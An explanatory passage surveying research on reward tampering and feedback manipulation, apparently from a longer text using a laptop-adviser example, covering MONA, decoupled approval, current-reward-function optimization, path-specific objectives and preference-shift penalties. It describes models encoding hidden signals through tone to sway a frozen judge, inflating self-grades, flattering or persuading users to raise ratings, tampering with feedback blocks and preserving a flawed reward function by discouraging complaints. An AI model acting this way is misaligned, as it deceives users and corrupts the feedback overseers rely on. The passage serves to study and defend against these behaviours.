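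The model in training couldn't work out a code with its own later self, but it soon learned to exploit the frozen model. It conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the tone swayed the frozen model's decisions. When the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality, the decisions changed too. The model learned this hack even though training was still myopic.

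Two summaries from the earlier experiment, in which training passed credit back in the ordinary way, show how tone can convey an applicant's nationality without mentioning it. Both were about a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio when she was Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when she was English.

This fits the earlier finding that the loan hack at first needed little coordination between its steps, because a slanted summary was enough to steer a model that had never learned to interpret the slant.

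The laptop adviser could do the same. In the earlier two-chat hack, suggesting the clip test worked only if the adviser reassured the user on day 10. Suppose the operator simulates the month and has a frozen copy of the adviser handle the day-10 chat. If that copy tends to reassure people who complain, suggesting the clip test raises the simulated rating from 3 to 5, which beats the 4 for candid advice. If the copy gives honest help, the rating stays at 2 and the hack fails. The operator's protection against the hack then depends on how the frozen copy responds to complaints, which the operator may never have checked.

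### Six ways of building approval

The frozen-model experiment uses one way to construct the approval that MONA adds to the immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. Those further down the list make the approval depend more on what the agent would actually achieve.

The three safest are the forecasts described earlier. An overseer who imagines finishing the task personally stops any plan they couldn't carry out, one who forecasts an action's usefulness stops plans whose benefit they can't see, and a research team or prediction market stops only plans that it can't follow either. In the other three, someone plays the task out:

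- **A run finished by the overseer.** The overseer completes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the resulting reward. This stops hacks that the overseer is very unlikely to complete. It doesn't stop the agent from nudging the overseer into completing one unawares, as the loan model did with its frozen partner.
- **A simulated run finished by the agent.** The overseer lets the agent complete the task in a simulator and scores the consequences. This stops only the hacks that rely on something the simulator leaves out. With a perfect simulator, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning.
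- **A real run finished by the agent.** The overseer waits for the actual outcome and calculates approval from it. This is ordinary reinforcement learning again, and stops nothing.

Hindsight simulation most resembles a run finished by the overseer, with the simulated customer in the overseer's place. The customer reads the assistant's words, acts on them, and gets a result that determines the feedback. If the simulation also included later conversations with the assistant, it would be closer to a simulated run finished by the agent.

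The order of the list is based on argument, and researchers have tested only parts of it. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath tested exact, distorted and learned forecasts in the box-pushing world, and left both kinds of simulated run to future work. It would be useful to measure how sharply safety declines between a forecast and a simulation, because most practical schemes will probably fall between the two.

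### Where the two teams disagree

Liang and colleagues object to feedback based on foresight because people who judge an answer before its consequences have to predict them, and an assistant can corrupt the prediction. Farquhar and colleagues think hindsight is the problem for very capable systems, since optimizing for outcomes can produce strategies that nobody understands. They describe hindsight simulation as a way to address sycophancy, a single-step hack, but present the frozen-model result as a concrete example of how hindsight feedback fails. They would rather keep approval based on foresight and deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as tools that help people judge difficult answers.

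The experimental results are compatible because the teams studied different failures. In the shop, an assistant lied within one conversation, and the outcome revealed the lie. In the loan task, an early step prepared for a later one, so rewarding the outcome also rewarded the preparation.

A further difference, how sound the outcome was as a test, probably matters more to an operator. The shop's outcome was sound, since a television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, while the loan task's was flawed because the researchers had built it to reward decisions that followed nationality. The shop assistant also influenced the customer's purchase, and hindsight training rewarded it for doing so well, but influencing the decision-maker is harmless when only good decisions earn reward. Whether to show evaluators a simulated outcome therefore depends on whether they can judge the outcome better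 than they can forecast it. They almost certainly can for export times, but a simulation of whether someone is living well after leaving a job may give them little more than a vivid story.

An operator can combine both ideas by training each chat only on its own score and basing that score on a simulation of how the chosen laptop handles the user's workload. The simulation contains no later chats, so the slim laptop scores 2 even if the adviser suggests testing short clips or says that every laptop runs hot. The heavy laptop scores 4. This is more like giving MONA's technician a good benchmarking tool than like replaying the month.

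### What breaks the shield

The most tempting mistake is to simulate the user's later opinion. An operator who wants satisfied users gives a model the whole chat and asks it to predict how the user will rate the laptop in 30 days. If the adviser has told the user that slow exports are normal, an accurate model will predict a high rating. The adviser is then rewarded for persuasion, just as it would be with a real questionnaire. A more accurate simulator makes this worse, since a cruder one might miss the effect of the adviser's claim on the rating.

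Some training methods already take reward from a simulated user's reaction. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user generates a reward for each of the assistant's replies as part of its own internal state. Small assistants trained on these rewards satisfied more items on a checklist of what their answers should achieve than assistants trained on an outside judge's scores, and the training took much less computing. This result is encouraging for answer quality, but the reward comes from a simulated user who reads the assistant's replies, so nothing prevents the assistant's words from influencing it. A checklist of this kind is also a poor test of whether an assistant has lowered someone's expectations.

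An AI's words can also influence its score through the evaluator. Liang and colleagues kept the conversation away from the world model, but their evaluator still read it alongside the outcome. This probably did little harm in the shop, because the evaluator's instructions restated the customer's requirement, which the assistant couldn't change. A laptop user's standards are easier to change. An evaluator who has just read that all laptops run hot may find a simulated month of stalled exports acceptable. The operator should give the evaluator the simulated month and the goals the user stated before the chat, and leave out the adviser's side of the conversation.

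Simulating later conversations creates another opportunity for manipulation, as the day-10 example showed, but leaving them out also has a drawback. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) proposes starting each simulation from a real conversation and running it for only a few turns, because a simulator's errors build up over time. It also warns that an assistant trained on one or two simulated turns may not learn to ask clarifying questions, whose benefit comes later. A short optimization horizon has much the same drawback.

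The protection can also weaken after launch if the operator updates the world model with real users' 30-day reports, for the same reason that training a forecaster on those reports is risky. Updating it with export times or repair records instead avoids most of this risk.

Before training starts, an operator can test whether the adviser's wording leaks into the simulation or the score. The operator takes a set of simulated purchases and swaps the adviser's messages between a candid version and a flattering one, while keeping each user's goals, workload and chosen laptop fixed. Neither the simulated month nor the evaluator's score should change by more than the usual variation between runs. If only the score changes, the wording is leaking through the evaluator's input. If the simulated month changes as well, the wording is reaching the world model.

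## Keeping feedback independent of the action it scores

If the adviser's wording affects its score, the operator can repair the shield meant to prevent this or change which action the score counts toward. In ordinary training, an action that tampers with the feedback is scored using the feedback it changed. *Decoupled approval* avoids this by drawing a second action, the *query action*, independently of the action taken, and training only on feedback about the query action. Another method, current-reward-function optimization, evaluates future outcomes with the current reward function, so the system gains nothing by changing that function.

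### Feedback that the agent can corrupt

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that feedback reaches the learner intact. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption and proposes a *corrupt-feedback* model, in which the agent takes an action and submits a query at each step. The user has a true answer to the query, but the agent's action may alter the answer before the agent receives it.

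In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used this model to look for a training method that still works despite tampering. Their first example, which is much like the laptop adviser, is a personal assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is and learns to make the user easier to satisfy. In their method, a supervisor answers each query by rating how much they approve of one possible action, taking its later consequences into account. Because the approval already covers those consequences, they set the discount factor to zero in training, as MONA does.

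No method can learn from feedback that an agent can corrupt in any way it likes. If tampering replaces every rating with a 5, for example, the ratings contain no information. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that tampering adds the same amount to every rating:

recorded rating = true approval of the query + c

The amount c can depend on what the agent has just done, but not on which action the query is about.

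### Two draws from one policy

One safe arrangement is for a person to rate each proposed action before the agent takes it, so that the action can't affect its own rating. This is impractical, because someone has to be available at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait:

1. The program draws an action a from the policy, and the agent carries it out.
2. It draws a query k separately from the same policy.
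3. The supervisor rates k, and the program records the rating d, which action a may have corrupted.
4. The program adjusts the policy as if the agent had taken k.

The counterfactual oracle described earlier relies on a similar separation, since it never learns from an answer that people have read.

With policy gradients, a family of methods that adjust a policy directly, the update is:

θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s)

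Here θ is the policy's adjustable numbers, α is the step size and s is the current situation. The last factor, ∇ log π(k | s), is the direction in which to change θ to make k more likely. A high rating therefore makes the query action k more likely. If the query action were always the action the program had just taken, this update would be ordinary training on approval.

The constant c cancels out for a simple reason. Replacing d with the true approval plus c splits the update into two parts. The first is the update that honest ratings would have produced. The second is c · ∇ log π(k | s). Because the program draws a and k independently, the average of this product is the average of c times the average of ∇ log π(k | s). The second average is always zero, since the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 and can't all rise together:

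Σ π(k | s) · ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

Tampering therefore makes individual updates noisier but doesn't change the average update. This argument fails for ordinary training, where c is large exactly when the update strengthens the tampering action.

### An example with two actions

Suppose honest work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the program then records:

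| Action taken | Rating if the query is honest work | Rating if the query is tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |

Ordinary training always rates the action the agent took, so honest work gets a 1 and tampering gets a 10. Decoupled training uses all four ratings. If the agent takes both actions equally often, honest work averages 6 and tampering averages 5. If the agent tampers 90% of the time, the averages are 10 and 9. Honest work always comes out ahead by 1, the true difference between the two actions, however often the agent tampers.

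We can check this with the update itself. Let θ be a single number that makes honest work more likely as it rises. When the two actions are equally likely, the direction factor is ½ for honest work and −½ for tampering. Leaving out the step size, the average update is then:

- **Decoupled training:** ½ × 6 × ½ − ½ × 5 × ½ = 0.25
- **Ordinary training:** ½ × 1 × ½ − ½ × 10 × ½ = −2.25

Ratings free of any tampering would also give 0.25.

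Uesato and colleagues ran this example 100 times from random starting points. Agents trained with decoupled policy gradients chose honest work more than 80% of the time in 95 runs, while those trained with ordinary approval did so in none. In the other five decoupled runs, the agent started out tampering so often that it never explored enough to learn. They also generated 1,000 random environments, each with ten situations and four actions. The decoupled agent achieved at least 80% of the return of the policy the approval was based on in all of them, while the ordinary approval agent did so in 35%.

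Independence at each step was not enough for Q-learning. The policy changes during training, and when it favors tampering, the agent both tampers more and requests feedback on tampering more often. Inflated ratings then mostly raise the estimated value of tampering. A similar correlation, between current and previous actions, misled the Q-learning agents of Krueger and colleagues. Uesato and colleagues fixed the problem by making updates larger for actions on which the agent rarely requests feedback. With that correction, the agent learned to do honest work in 98% of runs, compared with 15% without it.

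### Moving the blocks that store the rating

The main experiment took place in REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. The agent's task was to collect small apples worth 1 each, then stand on a sensor to unlock a door and collect a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded and true feedback ever differed by more than 10.

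The approval came from a network that had learned the task from secure rewards. This network did not check for tampering or penalize it, which makes the test harder and more realistic.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
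| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training on approval with a discount factor of zero, which cut tampering from 78% to 18% with policy gradients. Decoupling then cut it to 6%. The ordinary approval agents didn't seek out blocks, but threw one if they came across it on the way to the apples. The agent with secure feedback had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental.

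These figures average only two training runs per method, though the researchers tested the resulting agents over 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 points between runs, except under standard training, where three runs differed by 20 points. When the researchers added a penalty from a tampering detector to standard training, the agent still tampered in 84% of episodes.

In a second, simpler task, the network that provided approval had learned to avoid tampering, and all the approval agents tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. So decoupling seems to matter most when the supervisor can't recognise tampering and the opportunity to tamper lies on the agent's normal route.

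The experiment dates from 2020 and is now mainly of historical interest, but it remains good evidence that the mechanism works beyond tabular settings, at least when tampering mostly shifts all ratings together. Its agents collected apples, and each took about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate.

### A persuaded user

The operator could decouple the laptop adviser's feedback from its actions by having it draft two replies to each question, sending one and asking the user to rate the other. The user would have to predict how well the rated reply would work, because they would not have spent a month following it. Decoupled approval therefore gives up outcome reward, as MONA does.

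The method should work well against simple flattery. If a compliment puts the user in a good mood and adds a point to whatever they rate next, the point cancels out. The cancellation isn't quite exact on a scale that stops at 5, because a rating of 5 can't rise.

Persuasion is different, because it raises some ratings and lowers others. Suppose the adviser sometimes gives candid advice and sometimes says that every laptop runs hot. A user who has heard the reassurance prefers more of it and finds the candid draft alarmist:

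| Reply sent | Rating of the candid draft | Rating of the reassuring draft |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 4 | 2 |
| Reassuring | 3 | 5 |

In ordinary training, candour is rated 4 and reassurance 5, so reassurance is favoured. Under decoupled training, let p be the share of replies that are reassuring. The candid draft then averages 4 − p and the reassuring draft averages 2 + 3p, so candour scores higher only when p is below one half. Training therefore reinforces whichever kind of reply the adviser mostly gives at the start. These ratings are invented, but any persuasion that mainly raises its own rating can produce such a tipping point.

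Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if it raises the feedback specifically for queries about itself, and they acknowledge that such actions violate their assumption. They suspect the guarantee could still hold if the agent rarely takes these actions, which fits the calculation above, but they leave the proof to others. An operator who relies on this should measure, before training begins, how often the adviser already reassures people.

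Persuasion can also outlast the chat. If the adviser convinces a user in January that heat is normal, the user may still believe it in March. The second row of the table then applies no matter which reply the adviser sends in March, and decoupled training teaches it to reassure that user.

A supervisor can judge whether an agent should throw a block without anyone throwing it, but they normally have to read a persuasive message to rate it. The message can therefore persuade them even if the adviser never sends it. If a technician rates the drafts without seeing the reply that went out, the sent reply can't affect the rating. The technician could still fall for the draft itself, as MONA's overseer could.

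### Language models that grade themselves

No published work seems to test decoupled approval itself on a language model. The closest experiment, in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025), separates the grades a model gives itself from its reward. The paper uses *wireheading* to mean manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. Africa and Ting trained two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles in one sentence.

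In two of the three conditions, the model did the task and then graded its own answer from 0 to 1. In one of these, the grade was the reward. In the other, the program ignored the grade and rewarded the model according to an outside answer key. The prompts were identical, so a difference in grades should come from whether the grade determined the reward. In the third condition, the control, the model received the outside reward and gave no grades.

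When the grades counted, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the control model. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grades counted and 0.55 when they didn't. Africa and Ting attribute the 0.55 to ordinary overconfidence, but some of it may come from how they scored accuracy. They compared each summary with a reference, which can understate the accuracy of a good summary that uses different words.

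Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20, even when the grades counted. This suggests that inflation is worse where quality is harder to judge, which is a concern for life advice. Models that inflated their grades sometimes still did the task well. Mistral, for example, reached 75% accuracy in arithmetic while inflating its grades.

The experiment supports keeping a model's self-assessment out of its reward. It doesn't test the cancellation argument, because it replaced the corrupted feedback with secure feedback, and decoupled approval is meant for cases where no secure feedback exists. Africa and Ting also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even if they didn't affect its reward, for example to influence whether a company deploys it.

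### Judging the future by today's reward function

Current-reward-function optimization tackles persuasion from another direction. Everitt and colleagues trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code, including the code that defines their goals. Suppose a function R converts each state of the world into a reward, and either the user or the agent can change that function over time. At time k, an ordinary agent maximizes:

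Rₖ₊₁(sₖ₊₁) + Rₖ₊₂(sₖ₊₂) + …

It can therefore gain by making the later functions more generous. An agent that optimizes the current function maximizes this instead:

Rₖ(sₖ₊₁) + Rₖ(sₖ₊₂) + …

An agent can predict how the world will change but score every future state with today's reward function. If it installed a new function that gave the maximum reward for everything, its score under today's function would not rise, because no extra work would get done.

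Under the earlier formula for a user's rating, 4 + m − s, the adviser could raise the slim laptop's score from 2 to 5 by lowering the user's standard, s. If the operator calculates the score using the standard recorded before the chat, the slim laptop still scores 2 and the heavy one 4.

#### Agents that anticipate a change

In the future, the agent will optimize whatever reward function it has then, so its later actions may work against its current aims. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that take this into account when planning and agents that ignore it.

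They illustrate the difference with a gridworld in which an agent pushes objects into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also walk around the user, or step on tiles that change the reward for each kind of object. The best strategy depends on the agent:

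| Agent | Best strategy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Change the settings to reward both, then collect both |
| Current function, anticipating changes | Avoid the user and the settings, and collect rocks |
| Current function, ignoring changes | Let the user correct the function, and collect diamonds |

The anticipating agent has an incentive to preserve its current reward function, including any mistakes in it, though it doesn't tamper to get easier rewards. If the laptop adviser's operator planned to revise the scoring after reading users' complaints, an anticipating adviser could gain by discouraging complaints.

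An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function has no reason to resist them, but it plans as though the current function will last. It may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, then have to remove them to make room for diamonds when the function changes. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between this kind of agent and one that anticipates changes depends on whether it matters more to let the user change the function or to protect it from accidents. They also cite analyses suggesting that some common learning algorithms naturally anticipate changes while others, such as Q-learning, ignore them, so an operator could end up with either kind of agent unintentionally.

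#### When the function is partly in the user's head

These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This is plausible when the reward function is a computer program, but a user's standards also affect what the user does. Suppose the recorded standard is that exports should never stall. The adviser could persuade the user that long films aren't worth making, so the user exports only short clips. The month then scores well by the recorded standard because exports no longer stall, even though the user has given up the film.

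Fixing the standard also doesn't protect the other number in the formula, which comes from the user's memory of the month. Everitt and colleagues treat such false information as a separate problem, which they call tampering with the reward function's input. An operator can reduce this problem by using export times instead of the user's memory.

### Checking each experience before learning from it

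Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea into a practical training method, which they say earlier work had not done. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the program trains two copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without it, then scores the resulting policies with the agent's current estimate of reward. The agent learns from the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score.

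If every estimate of a policy's true value is off by at most ε, the check rejects any experience that would make the agent worse by more than 2ε. The bound is 2ε because the check compares two policies, and one estimate could be too high while the other is too low.

The researchers tested the method in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. Ordinary agents learned to hack the reward. In all seven tasks, agents with the check performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. On the robot tasks, training took between 1.8 and 4.2 times as long. The experiments included no language models, and the researchers had themselves added the hacking opportunities to the robot tasks.

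The check depends on the agent's first estimate of reward, so it needs early data without any hacking. In one gridworld, an agent with no such data hacked just as the ordinary agent did. If the first estimate already favours a hack, the check can allow that hack and entrench the mistake. This could happen if an operator built the laptop adviser's first estimate from ratings by flattered users.

A simpler approach is to freeze the reward estimate after the initial data and drop the check. Opryshko and colleagues found that this worked as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but failed badly where the frozen estimate contained errors.

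Another gridworld more closely resembles persuasion. The agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but stepping into a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. The method avoided the bucket only when the researchers gave it a model of the world that the bucket couldn't distort. An adviser would likewise need a model of users that distinguishes a persuaded user from one who has had a good month.

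### Genuine changes of mind

A frozen reward function can also be wrong because the user has learned something. Suppose someone asks for the thinnest laptop, then discovers through two weeks of editing that speed matters more to them. Their original standard penalizes the heavy laptop they now prefer. Training on the original standard would teach the adviser to keep recommending thin laptops, even to people who are likely to change their minds for good reasons.

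Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call a related danger *reward lock-in*. In their example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who at first hates them. The first showing earns −100 but converts him, and each later showing earns 100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. A system that always uses his original preferences won't show him the theories. But if Bob already believes them when that system arrives, it will keep showing them to him.

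They raise the same concern about a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences once and then optimizes for them. If the client initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage those patterns, even if the client would otherwise have come to question them.

We can't tell from the mathematics alone which version of a person to trust. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers with a different story can make the system's influence seem desirable. They compared eight ways of defining what an AI system should optimize when preferences change. Each either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical, in many cases allowing only inaction.

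An operator can still allow the recorded standard to change. For example, a person who isn't part of the adviser's training could ask users on day 15 whether their original goals still fit, and record the reasons for any change. The operator can update the standard for a user who now wants speed because their own exports took an hour on the laptop. If another user has stopped minding slow exports because the adviser called them normal, the operator has good reason to keep the old standard. Many cases will be harder to classify, since people's minds are often changed by both their experience and what someone tells them about it.

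## Removing credit for changes made in the user

Sorting users' changes of mind into good and bad ones is hard. An operator can avoid some of that work by giving the adviser no credit for any change it makes in the user. The user may still change, but the operator calculates the score as if the adviser had not caused the change. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) developed a general version of this idea three years before MONA and showed that decoupled approval and current-reward-function optimization can both be read as versions of it.

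### What makes a state delicate

A *delicate state* is a part of the world that is subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if designers find it hard to write a reward for it, and manipulable if deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, because nobody can write a good reward for every set of beliefs, and a system that gains by changing them could do a lot of damage.

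Farquhar and colleagues list several reasons why a state can be subtle. There may be no ethical ranking of its possible values, or designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. They may be unable to enforce a reward because the agent can alter the program that calculates it. The law may forbid the reward, as when deliberately moving a market price counts as manipulation. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law and leave its political consequences to others. The laptop adviser's problem is mostly one of ranking, because an operator can't say whether a user ought to care more about finishing a film or about enjoying short clips.

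Leaving a delicate variable out of the reward doesn't always remove the incentive to change it. If the user's standards affect the rating, the adviser can gain by changing them even when the operator's scoring rule doesn't include them.

### Scoring an action as if the user had developed by default

Let a be the action that the operator wants to score and Z the delicate variables. Let ā be a default action, such as sending a plain specification sheet. Ordinary training uses the return that follows when everything responds to the action:

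ordinary score = return(a, Zₐ)

A *path-specific objective* uses this instead:

path-specific score = return(a, Z_ā)

In words, the agent takes action a and the rest of the world responds to it, but the delicate variables take the values they would have had under the default action. The full definition also subtracts the default action's return. That amount is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action scores best.

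In a causal diagram, removing this credit means deleting the arrows into the delicate variables from the action and from anything the action affects. The arrows out of the delicate variables stay, so the agent can still respond to whatever tastes the user has. No path now runs from the action through those tastes to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over them. It also has no incentive to keep them from changing, unlike an agent that is penalized for every side effect.

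The designer needs a *counterfactual baseline*, an estimate of how the delicate variables would have developed by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three:

| Baseline | How the designer fills in the delicate variables | For the laptop adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Simulate a trusted policy acting instead | Standards after a month if the user had received only a specification sheet |
| State | Apply a rule for how they usually drift | The original standard, adjusted for how laptop owners' standards usually move |
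| Fixed state | Keep their present value | The standard recorded before the chat |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. The fixed state is the easiest to use and works best when the variable would have changed little anyway.

Whichever baseline the designer picks, the estimate must not depend on the action or on anything the action affects. An operator could easily violate this requirement by estimating "usual" drift from the adviser's own users. If the adviser has been lowering those users' standards, the estimate will include that decline, which will then count as natural drift in the next round of training.

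### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gets the agent there late, for a reward of 1. The short route gives a reward of 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which gives no reward by itself but clears the short route.

With a fixed-state baseline, the designer scores every plan as if the person were still on the path:

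| Plan | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Take the short way | 0 | 0 |
| Barge, then take the short way | 10 | 0 |

The ordinary agent barges, while the path-specific agent takes the longer route. The researchers say a penalty for barging would also work here, but they designed the method for cases where nobody knows how to score the delicate state and so can't write such a penalty.

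If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short way and collects 10. The researchers tested this by making the agent act at random a tenth of the time, so it sometimes barged by accident. Its average return rose to 1.43 because it took the clear path after an accident. They then recalculated the returns with a penalty of 11 for barging, which the agents had not seen in training. The path-specific agent that sometimes acted at random averaged 0.9, while an ordinary agent that barged on purpose averaged −1.

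Farquhar and colleagues think it is often right for an agent to adapt in this way, but it can cause trouble with an adviser. Suppose the operator records a user's standard before each chat, and a careless remark by the adviser in January happens to lower it. The operator will then score March's advice against the lower standard. The adviser never had a reason to lower the standard, but accidental changes can pile up because each new record includes the earlier changes. Recording the standard once, before the first chat, prevents this.

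### Choosing what to hold fixed for the adviser

Advice works by changing what people believe. If the operator marks all of the user's beliefs as delicate, the adviser gets no credit for persuading someone to buy the right laptop, and candid advice scores the same as flattery. The operator can instead remove only the arrow from the user's beliefs to the later report. This keeps the arrow from beliefs to the purchase, which is how advice is supposed to help.

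Under the earlier formula, rating = 4 + m − s, the choice of baseline makes no difference to which laptop scores higher. The same baseline standard, s, enters both scores and cancels out when we compare them. The choice matters when the user's preferences determine what counts as a good month. Take the earlier user who asks for the thinnest laptop but learns from editing to care more about speed, and suppose the slim laptop scores 5 for thinness and 2 for speed, while the heavy one scores 2 and 4:

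| Preferences used for scoring | Slim laptop | Heavy laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat (speed counts for 25%) | 4.25 | 2.5 |
| After a month with only a specification sheet (75%) | 2.75 | 3.5 |

The slim laptop scores higher under the fixed state, but the heavy one scores higher under the policy baseline because that baseline accounts for what the user would have learned without the adviser.

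### Why a trial can't settle the score

No operator can observe the heavy laptop's score in that table, because it combines the results of a month with that laptop and the preferences the same user would have formed in a different version of that month. A randomized trial shows how each version goes on average, but no user lives through both, so the trial doesn't show which results and preferences belong to the same user.

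Farquhar and colleagues state the problem more generally, using an earlier theorem about causal effects. The problem arises when the action changes a variable that affects the reward by two routes, one that counts and one that the designer has cut. The month with the laptop is such a variable, because it produces the export times, which count, and also shapes the user's preferences, a change that doesn't count. To calculate the score, the month would have to take two values at once, one for each route. Experiments alone therefore can't identify the path-specific effect, except for effects within a single step.

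Extra assumptions can fill the gap, such as assuming that the chance events affecting the user's month with the heavy laptop are independent of those that would have shaped their preferences by default. A designer can assume this in a simulator, but it may well fail among real users, since someone with a sudden deadline will push any laptop harder and also become more demanding.

If the operator misjudges how the user would develop naturally, the adviser can learn to recommend the wrong laptop. But this error doesn't restore the incentive to change the user, as long as the operator's estimate ignores what the adviser did.

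### A recommender that changed its readers anyway

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on the simulated news recommender used by Krueger and colleagues, which has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users become more interested in the topics the system shows them. An outer loop of population-based training selects among the recommenders every ten steps, and ordinarily favours those whose users have become predictable.

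The researchers marked readers' preferences as delicate and calculated the outer loop's score as if those preferences had followed a baseline. They did not mark loyalty as delicate, reasoning that a recommender may fairly earn it through good service. That seems reasonable for news, but less so for a chat assistant, whose users may return out of attachment.

Over 100 random seeds, all three baselines reduced the drift in preferences compared with ordinary selection, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy and the rate of change in loyalty stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping reduced drift at first but increased it later, because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate. The researchers plot the drift without stating final values, so the direction of these differences is clearer than their size.

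Readers' preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random. In this simulation, showing readers a topic always makes them like it more, and an accurate recommender repeatedly shows them the same topics. Removing the incentive to change readers' preferences therefore reduced the drift but did not eliminate it.

The method therefore needs a third condition, which Farquhar and colleagues call stability. A delicate state is *stable* if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them in many directions. But if the articles a reader finds most interesting also happen to radicalize them, a path-specific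 recommender would still show those articles, because the reader's interest earns reward whether or not the radicalization does.

Showing that a state is stable is much harder than showing that it is unstable, which a single example can do. The researchers regard stability as an empirical question and a matter of degree. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that people's values are stable. Its participants discussed dilemmas with one of three language models, which withheld recommendations and left the decision to them. People's average value priorities still shifted toward personal concerns in all three groups, and their favourable opinions of the conversations didn't reveal this shift. It may matter little, because the dilemmas weren't the participants' own and the paper describes the shift as temporary. But it shows that an assistant can move people's values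 without recommending anything, and a path-specific objective wouldn't necessarily stop that.

### Penalizing the change itself

When a system changes users as a side effect, a designer can measure the change and penalize it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed doing this before launch. They trained a model on records of what earlier recommenders had shown users and what the users had chosen, then used it to predict how an undeployed recommender would change users' preferences.

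They didn't try to define a bad change. They named a few changes they considered reasonably safe and penalized systems for straying from them. One safe course was for users to keep their starting preferences. Another was for preferences to move as they would if the recommender showed items at random, which the researchers call natural preference shifts. The penalized system maximizes a sum:

engagement judged by current preferences + engagement judged by starting preferences + engagement judged by natural preferences

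The researchers tested this on simulated users with preferences arranged on a circle. Users began close together, and in two regions of the circle they chose less randomly, so a recommender could earn more by moving them there. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated users, for short-sighted systems and for ones trained over a long horizon:

| Engagement judged by | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
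|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement and drove users' preferences into one region. What users ended up consuming had slightly negative value when judged by their starting preferences. With the penalty, their preferences stayed much closer to where they began.

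The penalized systems were trained to maximize the sum, so its rise from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that training worked, but not whether users were better off. The penalty also reduced engagement. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but it was about 30% for the long-horizon system, whose engagement fell below that of the short-sighted system with no penalty.

A real operator would have to train and test with the learned model of users, since nobody can look up a person's true preferences. When the researchers also trained systems in the learned simulation, the model estimated sums of 15.15 with the penalty and 7.17 without it. The true sums were 15.52 and 3.36. The model ranked the systems correctly, but its estimate for the manipulative one was more than twice the true sum. Such a model may be good enough for choosing between two systems, but it could badly mislead a designer who uses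 it to decide whether a single system is safe enough.

The users in this experiment followed a formula from economics, and the researchers designed the environment so that manipulation would be rewarded. The researchers also had to assume they knew how people with given preferences choose among items. They describe the work as a first step.

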